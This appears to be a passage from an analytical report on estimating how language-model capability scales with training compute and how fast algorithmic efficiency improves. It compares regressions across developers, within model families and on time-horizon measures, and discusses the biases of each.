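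Whitfill attributes the experimental figure of 0.37 both to Hoffmann and colleagues, who ran the experiments, and to a later replication, but Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit gave 0.285. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. They traced the difference mainly to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, so 0.37 is the better number. The 0.04 figure comes from the March 2024 version of Ho and colleagues' paper. The exponent of 0.030 described earlier comes from another version, and 0.37 is about twelve times as large.

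For selection alone to turn 0.37 into 0.04, c/s² would have to be about −0.89, so developers with more data would have to tend to use it less well. Even if hidden quality and detrended log data had a perfect negative correlation, the standard deviation of hidden quality would have to be 89% of that of detrended log data. With a correlation of −0.5, it would have to be 1.8 times as large. In the simulation that doubled the rate of progress, c/s² only had to be about −0.25.

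The factor of nine also leaves out the error in β_year, although Whitfill's proof shows that this coefficient is biased too. Ho and colleagues' estimates of 0.036 for β_year and 0.040 for β imply a rate of progress of 0.90 a year on a logarithmic scale. Correcting both coefficients for a c/s² of −0.89 gives

true rate = 0.11 × (0.90 + g_D) − g_D

where g_D is the yearly growth of log dataset size. If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, the true rate would be negative. With the 2.6-fold growth implied by the simulation, each year's algorithms would need more than twice as much data as the previous year's for the same result. That is absurd, and it contradicts the theorem's own condition that algorithms improve. The calculation relies on Whitfill's simplified equation, with data as the only input, but it makes selection very unlikely as the whole explanation.

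The irreducible loss is a better candidate for explaining the gap. The experimental exponent describes only how fast the rest of the loss falls. Ho and colleagues' main model has no irreducible term, so its exponents must describe how fast the total loss falls, which is much slower in percentage terms. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a model with unlimited parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.01, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so only a tenth of the loss can be reduced by adding data. A 1% increase in data therefore reduces the total loss by about 0.036%, even though the exponent is 0.37. With 10 billion tokens, the reduction is 0.074%. Early language models were often trained on far less text, which would make the difference less extreme, but the missing term could still account for much of the gap.

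Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss barely changed their exponents. However, they estimated the added term at about zero for their main collection of text, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.25. A model with an irreducible loss of zero is almost the same as a model without one, so we should expect similar exponents. The value of 1.82 comes from different text and may not apply to their collections, but an irreducible loss of zero would mean that a good enough model could predict every next word with certainty.

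Their preferred explanation is the range of the data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. They also note that their results imply that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues ran training experiments too, and fitted a law without an irreducible term, so small exponents can appear without any selection by developers.

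The fitting method may also have contributed, because Ho and colleagues used a penalty that favours coefficients close to zero. Errors in the recorded dataset sizes would also tend to flatten the slope.

These explanations do not all affect the estimated rate of progress in the same way. If only a tenth of the loss can still fall, the percentage effects of more data and of another year of progress are a tenth of β and a tenth of β_year, so their ratio is unchanged. An exponent that is nine times too small for this reason would leave the estimated rate of progress roughly right, whereas selection would distort it. The gap between 0.04 and 0.37 is therefore weak evidence about the size of c, or even its sign.

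## Comparisons across developers

If some developers have better recipes than others, giving each developer its own intercept removes the constant part of the difference. Mertens and colleagues did this for hundreds of language models in the study that estimated the slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their position to proprietary techniques (the "secret sauce" of the title) or to compute. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their research group, scale alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That conclusion depends on the slope, which varies a good deal with the models in the sample.

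### What the regression compares

The data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources and collected token counts by hand from release papers and developers' websites. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering.

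Their regression is

log-odds of MMLU-Pro score = constant + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

where β is the compute elasticity in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. The three periods run from October 2022 to September 2023, from October 2023 to June 2024 and from July 2024 to March 2025. Mertens and colleagues interpret the period effects as progress that all developers share and the developer effects as secret sauce, which in their definition includes good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers. The residual is whatever remains particular to one model.

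With effects for developer and release period in the regression, β depends only on the variation in compute that these two do not predict. Some of this variation is between large and small models that one developer released in the same period, which is close to a comparison within a model family. The rest comes from differences in how fast developers' compute grows. If Meta's compute grows faster than Google's from one period to the next, and Meta's scores also rise faster, the regression attributes the extra gain to compute.

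Comparing growth in this way is reliable only if all developers' algorithms improve at the same rate. Suppose that Alder's algorithmic lead over Birch had grown from fourfold in 2023 to sixteenfold in 2025. Alder-2 Large would then score 82. From Alder-1 to Alder-2 Large, compute rises a hundredfold and the score rises by 36 points. From Birch-1 to Birch-2 Small, compute stays the same and the score rises by 10. A regression on those four models with developer and year effects attributes the 26-point difference to the hundredfold increase in compute. This gives a slope of 13 points per tenfold increase, although the true slope is still 10.

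The developer effects control for even less in most of the sample. Only 122 of the models come from the ten major developers: DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's model group), Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues sorted the makers of the other 687 models (85%) into three groups by the average compute of their models, and gave each group a single intercept. A skilled start-up and a careless one in the same group share that intercept, so even a constant difference between them stays in the residual. For these models, the regression is closer to an ordinary cross-section than the term "developer fixed effects" suggests.

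### Results as multiples of compute

To restate an effect as a compute factor M, one asks how much extra compute would raise the log-odds by the same amount. For an effect δ,

β log₁₀(M × C) = β log₁₀ C + δ

so β log₁₀ M = δ, and

M = 10^(δ/β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so M = 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of an otherwise similar model from the last period.

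The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so shared progress averaged a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. This is fairly close to the factor of 2.8 a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Whitfill and colleagues, using slopes from two model families, also estimate about 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Their figure includes the proprietary gains that Mertens and colleagues count separately, so the agreement is less meaningful than it looks.

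The timing of the gain is also odd, because the effect for the middle period (0.702) is slightly above the effect for the last one. By this estimate, all the shared progress happened before mid-2024. Developers surely did not stop learning from one another then, so the period effects probably also reflect changes in the mix of models on the leaderboard.

The same formula turns the developer effects into efficiency relative to small developers:

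| Developer | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 62× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23× |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× |
| Qwen | 0.667 (0.198) | 7× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× |

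The order would surprise most people in the field, since DeepSeek comes last despite being famous for doing a lot with little compute. Its best-known model, R1, is presumably not in the sample because it is a reasoning model. Microsoft is near the top, probably because its small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models, which is a form of distillation. The factors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise, with standard errors nearly as large as the effects. With β held at 0.789, the 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550.

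Models from the same developer also differ widely. The 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency corresponds to about 1.27 log-odds, the difference between scoring 30% and 60%. Some of the gap must come from specialised models that do poorly on a general test. Mertens and colleagues point out that the gap also includes any change in a developer's efficiency over time.

### Small and large models give different slopes

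Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for the major developers alone, then split those developers' 122 models into two groups at the median compute. They report the coefficients for all four samples but the compute factor for shared progress only for the first. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the formula to the other three. The ranges account for the standard error of the period effect but not that of β, so they are too narrow.

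| Sample | Models | β (standard error) | Last-period effect (standard error) | Implied shared progress | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× | 3.6× to 16× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× | 0.7× to 7× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× | 0.25× to 12× |
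| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× | 3.7× to 700× |

A tenfold increase in compute adds more than twice as much capability among the smaller models as among the larger ones. If one treats the two estimates of β as independent, they differ by about 2.4 standard errors, which would usually count as significant. But the standard errors allow for correlation among models from the same developer, and with ten or fewer developers, such standard errors tend to be too small.

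The implied shared progress differs by a factor of 30 between smaller and larger models, mostly because the formula divides by the slope, β, and then raises 10 to the result. An effect of 0.8 log-odds would be a factor of 5 with the slope for smaller models and 52 with the slope for larger ones. The ranges for the two groups overlap, so the data do not show that shared progress was faster for larger models.

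The developer effects are no more stable. Microsoft's lead over Google is about 18-fold among the smaller models and 1.2-fold among the larger ones. Nvidia's position changes even more. It ranks first in the full sample, but among the larger models it is the only major developer without a coefficient, which makes it the baseline. All the others have effects above 2. Taken literally, these effects would make even Meta more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, but a few unusual Nvidia models are a much more likely explanation for the gap.

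The slope is flatter for large models, whereas algorithms that work better at scale would make it steeper. Log-odds may not fully straighten the relation between compute and scores. Error in the compute figures could also explain the flatter slope, because such error tends to flatten slopes and the figures are least certain for large closed models. Selection could contribute too. Each half of the sample has a narrower spread of compute than the whole, which magnifies any bias from hidden efficiency, and the bias need not have the same sign in both halves.

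Mertens and colleagues tested two asymmetric versions of the log-odds scale and found very similar results. They also replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend in months, and the developer effects and shares of variance changed little each time. These robustness tests are useful checks on the choice of scale and the width of the periods, but they do not address the correlation between compute and the residual.

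Another test allowed β to differ between periods and gave estimates of 0.64 in the first, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. Neither later estimate differs significantly from the first, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful change. But the 95% interval for the change from the first period to the third runs from −0.22 to 0.54, so β could have fallen by a third or risen by more than 80%. The test also concerns change over time, whereas the large difference in the table is between sizes.

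### Does scale drive the frontier?

Mertens and colleagues measure the importance of scale partly by how much of the variance in scores it explains. They use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the variables to the regression in every possible order and averages the increase in explained variance from each. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance in the whole sample and 45% among the major developers. Developer effects account for 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and period effects for 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is unexplained.

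Compute can explain a large share of the variance in scores even when the estimated slope is wrong. Among the four invented models of 2025, compute alone explains 96% of the variance, and the slope is 12% too high. If the analyst keeps only the two large models, compute explains all of the variance, and the slope is 60% too high. The share also depends on how widely compute varies. In a sample where all developers used nearly the same amount, compute would explain almost none of the variance, however large its true effect.

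The figure of 80 to 90% comes from a different calculation, which covers the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the regression for each model and calculated the share due to compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

Calculating the share of a model's performance that comes from scale requires a zero point for compute, and log compute has no natural one. The published percentages match the regression coefficients if the zero point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount for a language model. With a zero point of 10²² FLOP, scale would account for 52% of Llama 2's performance and 81% of GPT-4.5's in the same regression. Neither choice is wrong, but a percentage that depends on this choice is weak evidence of what drives progress.

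The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 does not depend on the zero point. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% (after a correction for guessing), a gain of 2.5 log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 log-odds to scale, which is more than the whole gain, and another 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. A model effect of −1.3 offsets the excess.

If compute explains more than the whole gain, all other factors combined must have reduced capability. Dividing the gain by β gives 3.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, but actual compute grew by 3.7, so GPT-4.5 would have used its compute only a third as efficiently as a model Meta released a year and a half earlier. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but a slope that is too steep for large models or a compute estimate that is too high would produce the same result.

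The next table repeats the calculation with the slope for larger models. It also includes DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Mertens and colleagues used it as the endpoint in an appendix that leaves out third-party compute estimates for closed models. "Efficiency" covers everything except compute.

| From Llama 2 70B to | Growth in compute | Total gain (log-odds) | β | Gain from scale | Implied change in efficiency |
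|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5,000× | 2.5 | 0.789 | 2.9 | 0.33× |
| GPT-4.5 | 5,000× | 2.5 | 0.467 | 1.7 | 55× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80× | 1.8 | 0.789 | 1.5 | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80× | 1.8 | 0.467 | 0.9 | 110× |

The appendix gives the total gain for DeepSeek-V3 as 2.5, but the scores it lists, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply 1.8. Scale accounts for at least about half of the gain in every row. But the share left over ranges from negative to about half, and the estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of more than 300.

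The starting point is also below the real frontier of 2023. The best model from that period in the data is Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. GPT-4.5 had only about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, scale would have added about 0.79 between those two models, only slightly more than the 0.69 that the regression attributes to shared progress. The 5,000-fold growth is the gap in compute between a mid-sized open model and the largest closed one, and much of that gap already existed in 2023.

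The paper's evidence therefore does not fully support its larger claims. Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute, and that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth does. Both may well be true. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about competition in a different way. It argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot close the gap through efficiency. But the size of a slowdown depends on β, which for large models could be 0.47 or 0.79.

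### What developer effects leave in the residual

The most serious problem for estimating the slope is that efficiency may rise with a developer's compute. Epoch AI gives several reasons to expect this, including that testing whether an algorithm scales takes a lot of compute and that companies with large budgets can pay for the best researchers. A developer whose budget grows faster than its rivals' should then improve its recipe faster too, as Alder did in the example with the growing lead. The developer's constant intercept doesn't account for that improvement, so the estimate of β is too high. A forecaster might want to include the benefit of extra experiments in a prediction, but that benefit is separate from the effect of training compute with algorithms held fixed.

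Distillation has the opposite effect, because developers with little compute can train on the outputs of other companies' frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller. If developers rely on distillation less as their own compute grows, the estimate of β will be too low. Mertens and colleagues could not test whether developer effects changed because they had too few models per developer.

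Innovations that help large training runs more than small ones also make the slope steeper. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. With this method, effective compute rises by 5.56 orders of magnitude between those two sizes instead of 5, so the slope is 11% steeper.

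Such a method would also have no single compute factor, since M would be 1.1 for a small model and 4 for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues note that treating algorithms as a multiplier on compute requires progress to be independent of scale. The formula for M relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful over long periods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. It is less clear whether the same holds for the two and a half years that Mertens and colleagues cover.

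The regression also assumes that all developers have the same slope. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews "observational scaling laws", which allow each model family to convert compute into capability at its own rate. The original version used seven benchmark scores for 77 models and predicted performance better than scaling laws based on compute or parameter counts. If the slopes differ in Mertens and colleagues' data, 0.79 is an average that gives the most weight to developers whose models vary most in compute, and it may not match the slope of any company at the frontier.

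Algorithmic progress within each period is a smaller concern. Later models in a period tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, which inflates the estimate of β. Suppose algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and periods last nine to twelve months. The estimate would then be only 2 or 3% too high if compute is as spread out as its 1,321-fold range suggests. Even if the developer and period effects removed three quarters of the variance in log compute, the error would be 7 to 13%. Results are similar with quarterly periods, which also suggests that the problem is minor.

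Many of the 809 models are not independent observations. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and submit the result to the leaderboard. Mertens and colleagues assign each fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, and 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from only 211 base models. Entries with the same base share its compute figure and much of its quality. If the residuals of two such entries have a correlation of 0.5, the 770 entries carry about as much information on the slope as 330 independent ones. Clustering the standard errors by developer does not account for this correlation when different developers fine-tune the same model. A base model with dozens of versions also gets dozens of times the weight of a base model with one.

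Fine-tuning also makes it unclear whose efficiency a developer effect measures. An amateur's fine-tuned version of a Llama model gets most of its quality from Meta's training, but presumably counts towards one of the pooled groups. The small developers who serve as the baseline may therefore seem more efficient than they are.

### Other estimates from many developers' models

No reply to or replication of the study seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest parallel is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which draws on about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 new ones. It estimates the upper boundary of scores, rather than the average, at each level of pre-training compute. The boundary follows an S-shaped curve in log compute. It stayed stable over time on four of six tasks but moved upwards in mathematical reasoning.

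Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress in mathematics. When they replaced MMLU-Pro with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between models of the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers worked specifically on mathematics. Outside mathematics, a stable boundary and a 7.5-fold improvement in average efficiency could both be right if ordinary developers were catching up with the best ones. But selection can still bias the boundary. If the developers with the most compute also have the best recipes, both top and average scores rise more steeply with compute than compute alone would explain.

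Estimates of efficiency below the frontier are much higher than 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. These falls took at most two and a half years, so they amount to at least 5-fold and 36-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 60-fold a year. The median of the same trends is 16-fold a year, and the forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

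These rates describe record holders, so they depend on how many models are compared. If efficiency varies between models as much as the 41-fold gap implies, the best of 100 models is on average about four times as efficient as the best of 10, even with no technical progress. Distillation widens the difference further. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model and training the pruned model on the original's outputs.

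## Comparisons within model families

Comparing models within one family avoids much of the problem that developer effects have when a developer changes its training recipe. Meta trained the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so training the larger one took ten times the compute. If nothing else differs between them, γ is the difference in their scores divided by the difference in ln C, and the analyst doesn't need to know how good Meta's algorithms were.

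### What the models must have in common

The comparison assumes that the developer uses the same algorithms at every model size, and training data of the same mix and quality. It also assumes that the smaller models are not trained on the outputs of a larger model in the family, which would raise their scores and flatten the slope. Finally, it assumes that each model gets the same amount of training per parameter. If a developer trains a small model for much longer than its size warrants, that model gains less capability per unit of compute, which makes the estimated slope too steep.

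Developers often train every model in a family on about the same amount of text, whatever its size. The Llama 3.1 models were all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 37 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Long training makes commercial sense for small models because they are cheap to run. But frontier developers have usually increased the amount of text along with model size, so the slope of capability against compute within such a family may not apply to their models.

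### Families with slopes of their own

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt to put many model families on one capability scale. They wanted to predict performance on difficult tasks without training a series of models for the purpose. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families, and later tested some of their predictions on 20 newer models.

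They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. So a few numbers describe a model's scores quite well. For each of these numbers, S, they propose

S = θ ln C + ν

where each family has its own slope θ and its own intercept ν.

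Within families with a consistent recipe, the straight line fitted well (R² above 0.9). This is a weak test when a family has only three or four models and the scores rise with size. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also objects that the main component is largely a proxy for model size. If so, the scale favours benchmarks that separate large models from small ones, and some of the good fit results from how the scale was constructed.

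The table shows how much the slopes vary by comparing the smallest and largest models in each of six families on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that preceded MMLU-Pro. The slopes are calculated here from scores that Ruan and colleagues published, after correcting for guessing among four options.

| Family | Models (parameters) | Ratio of compute | MMLU score | Log-odds per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
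| LLaMA | 7B and 65B | 14× | 35.7% to 63.9% | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 10× | 43.8% to 69.8% | 1.49 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B and 72B | 180× | 39.4% to 77.2% | 1.01 |
| Yi | 6B and 34B | 5.7× | 64.1% to 76.4% | 0.92 |
| Qwen | 7B and 72B | 13× | 59.8% to 77.4% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | 8B and 70B | 9× | 66.5% to 79.2% | 0.79 |

The steepest slope is about twice the flattest. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so chance explains little of this difference. Differences in the amount of training data might explain more. The larger LLaMA models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the smaller ones on 1 trillion, while the Qwen1.5 models were trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion. The families with flat slopes also tend to start from higher scores, so the log-odds scale may not make the relation fully linear.

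If slopes differ between families, no single compute multiplier describes one family's advantage over another. Ruan and colleagues handle this by estimating how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a given model. Based on the MMLU figures above, Llama 2 would need 3.6 times Qwen 7B's compute to match that model, but only 1.3 times Qwen 72B's compute to match the larger one. The 1.3 estimate relies on extrapolating the Llama 2 line to twice the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

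In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that all families share their slopes and differ only in their intercepts. They considered separate slopes hard or even impossible to estimate with so few models per family. Using data on 30 families and 12 benchmarks, they predicted the scores of a family's larger models after seeing only its smallest one, often more accurately than competing methods. The results were similar when they used the two smallest models, enough to fit a separate slope for the family. This supports using a shared slope for prediction. It is weaker evidence that the true slopes are equal, because a line through two small models is so noisy that an average slope can predict better even when it is wrong for that family.

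### Family slopes and the pooled slope

Ho and colleagues used families in the *Rosetta Stone* paper to find a slope on the scale that became the ECI. Their model is

capability = k ln C + b

where k is γ under another name and b stands for a model's algorithmic quality. They left out distilled models and looked for families whose members shared the same algorithms and data. Only three had enough results, all from Meta and with four models each. The average slope was 0.168 units per e-fold of compute, which is about 4 ECI points, or 9 per tenfold increase.

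With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

Ho and colleagues also fit a single line to all models with known compute, regardless of developer or date. This pooled estimate gave a slope of 0.22, which they expect is too high because of omitted-variable bias.

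The estimated rate of progress also depends on which frontier is used. At each date, the capability frontier consists of the most capable models, and the efficiency frontier consists of the models with the highest b. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, except in the row for the average, where they span the estimates from the three families.

| Source of the slope | k (units per e-fold) | Yearly progress, capability frontier | Yearly progress, efficiency frontier |
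|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× (1 to 50) | 9× (3 to 40) |
| All models pooled | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.24) | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |

The best-known family estimate, 6×, and the pooled estimate, 3.5×, are not directly comparable because the first is for the capability frontier and the second is for the efficiency frontier. On either frontier, the family slopes imply progress more than twice as fast as the pooled slope does.

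Most of the spread comes from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain its low slope, since as far as they knew Meta had not distilled the smaller models. They were suspicious of the result but had no strong reason to drop it. The MMLU scores are a reason to take it seriously, because Llama 3's slope on MMLU is also about half of Llama 2's. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into the data, they could add Qwen 2.5, which has a slope of 0.15. The average slope fell slightly, to 0.1625, and estimated progress was about 5× a year.

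### What the gap says about bias

If the family slope is right, the pooled slope is too high by a factor of 0.22/0.168, or 1.31. The pooled regression doesn't control for date, so the omitted variable is all of ln A, including the progress that all developers share. The omitted-variable formula then implies that ln A rises by 0.31 for each unit of ln C, so a model with ten times the compute of another tends to be about twice as efficient.

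This estimate is noisy, since the ratio would be 1.1 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 1.8 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Treating the three families as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.27 for their average slope, which includes the pooled slope. Adding Qwen 2.5 narrows the interval to 0.11 to 0.22. So the gap has the expected sign, but sampling error could account for much of it.

The frontier's slower growth before April 2024 is also evidence for a slope below 0.22. With a slope of 0.22, or about 5 ECI points per e-fold, the earlier calculation implied that algorithms improved by only 1.1× a year in that period. The family slope and Ho and colleagues' growth figure of 0.352 units a year give a more plausible rate of 1.8×.

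The error in the pooled slope could come from better developers using more compute, or only from everything improving over time. Another regression in the *Rosetta Stone* paper helps distinguish these explanations because it includes the release date. It gives algorithmic progress of 20× a year (95% interval 7 to 40) and a gain of 0.37 units a year at fixed compute. Together these imply a slope of 0.37/ln 20, or about 0.12, which is below the family average.

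The upward bias therefore seems to come from shared progress. When the regression includes the date, its estimate is about a quarter lower than the family slope. This would happen if models with more compute than their contemporaries had worse algorithms, which may be true of some very large training runs. But errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and the interval for progress allows slopes from roughly 0.10 to 0.19, so the direction of the selection bias is still uncertain.

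Ho and colleagues also estimated progress without using a slope. They compared models of similar capability and found that the compute required fell by a median of about 10× a year, with estimates ranging from 2× to 400×. Among models with similar compute, capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year. Dividing 0.4 by ln 10 gives a slope of 0.17, almost exactly the family average. With ranges this wide, the agreement could easily be luck. Ho and colleagues trust these direct estimates less than their main ones, partly because a few models can dominate them. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models would imply that the compute required falls by a factor of about 5¹² a year.

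### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability as the logarithm of the time horizon. They chose the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because each covers several sizes and, in their judgement, involved little distillation or change in data quality. They fitted

ln(time horizon) = constant + γ ln C

with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark but a single γ. Their estimate of γ is about 0.454. Doubling compute would therefore lengthen the time horizon by 37%, and ten times the compute would make it 2.8 times as long.

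The 30 data points come from fewer than 30 models, because the same model can appear once for each benchmark. Llama 3.1 contributes only three sizes. Once the constants are removed, the common slope explains 90.6% of the variation in log time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues call the shared-slope R². It would equal 1 if the points in each group lay exactly on a line and all the lines had the same slope.

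The points level off at the top, where extra compute brings smaller gains. One possible reason is the fixed corpus. To adjust for the fixed corpus, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate each model's expected loss. They then replaced the model's actual compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss if parameters and text were optimally balanced.

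The 70-billion-parameter Llama model used about 9 times the compute of the 8-billion one, and the 405-billion one used about 6 times the compute of the 70-billion one. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the adjusted ratios are 17 and 5. The adjustment straightens the curve by stretching its lower part and slightly shortening its upper part. The shared-slope R² rises to 0.949.

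The size of the adjustment depends on constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues revised in a later replication. With their values, the ratios would be 28 and 9, and the Llama slope would be about a fifth lower than with the original constants.

Some curvature remains after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity change with compute, it fell as compute rose, and the R² increased to 0.972. They regard this as weak evidence of diminishing returns, but it agrees with the low Llama 3.1 slope in the *Rosetta Stone* paper and with the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models in regressions with developer effects. These results are not independent, since Llama 3.1 contributes to at least two of them.

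A high R² from a shared-slope fit is also weaker evidence about the slope than it seems. If one family's true elasticity were 0.35 and the other's were 0.55, and both lay on perfect lines over equally wide ranges of compute, a common slope of 0.45 would still give an R² of 0.953. If efficiency rose steadily with size within each family, the lines would be just as straight but too steep.

Differences of that size substantially change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing the yearly growth of ln(time horizon) by the elasticity γ and subtracting the yearly growth of ln C. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, its logarithm grows by 1.19 a year, and 1.19/0.454 is 2.62. They attribute 1.27 of this to algorithms, which is equivalent to the 3.5× a year mentioned earlier, and the remaining 1.35 or so to compute. With the same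 growth rates, an elasticity of 0.35 would imply algorithmic progress of nearly 8× a year, and an elasticity of 0.55 would imply 2.2×.

The calculation also requires growth and elasticity to refer to the same time horizon. The growth figure comes from agents working on software tasks from METR, the research organisation behind the metric. For the elasticity, Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred time horizons from benchmark results. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but with less care than METR usually takes, so they give those results less weight. If compute helps more with exam questions than with long software tasks, the inferred elasticity is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The slopes for different benchmarks were fairly similar, which is reassuring, but all the inferred values could still share an error.

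Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are a weak basis for generalising, and they do not treat the evidence as decisive. Their forecast of a compute slowdown still depends on the elasticity staying roughly constant beyond the range they studied.

### From open families to the frontier

Comparing models within families gives a less biased but much less precise estimate than pooling all models. Suppose a family has four models spread evenly over a tenfold range of compute, and each score has a random error of 0.05 units on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, about a month of frontier progress. The standard error of the slope is then 0.029. If the estimated slope is 0.168, one standard error either side gives algorithmic progress of between 4.5× and 8.5× a year. A hundredfold range would halve the standard error, but few families span that much compute.

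The family slope is still the better starting point for estimating γ. Its main weakness is the small number of families, which new releases can fix. An analyst can also use published information to check some of its assumptions, such as equal token counts, but the pooled slope depends on how developers chose their compute, which outsiders rarely know.

Most of the model families that researchers can study are open, because closed developers seldom publish compute figures. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. At 4 points per e-fold, that gap would be a factor of about 7 in effective compute, or about 16 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

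These slopes also come from older model families, which Meta and Alibaba released in 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If leading training runs have since grown fivefold a year, they now use more than 30 times as much compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* covers models up to 2026, but its boundaries combine all families, so they do not give a slope for any newer family.

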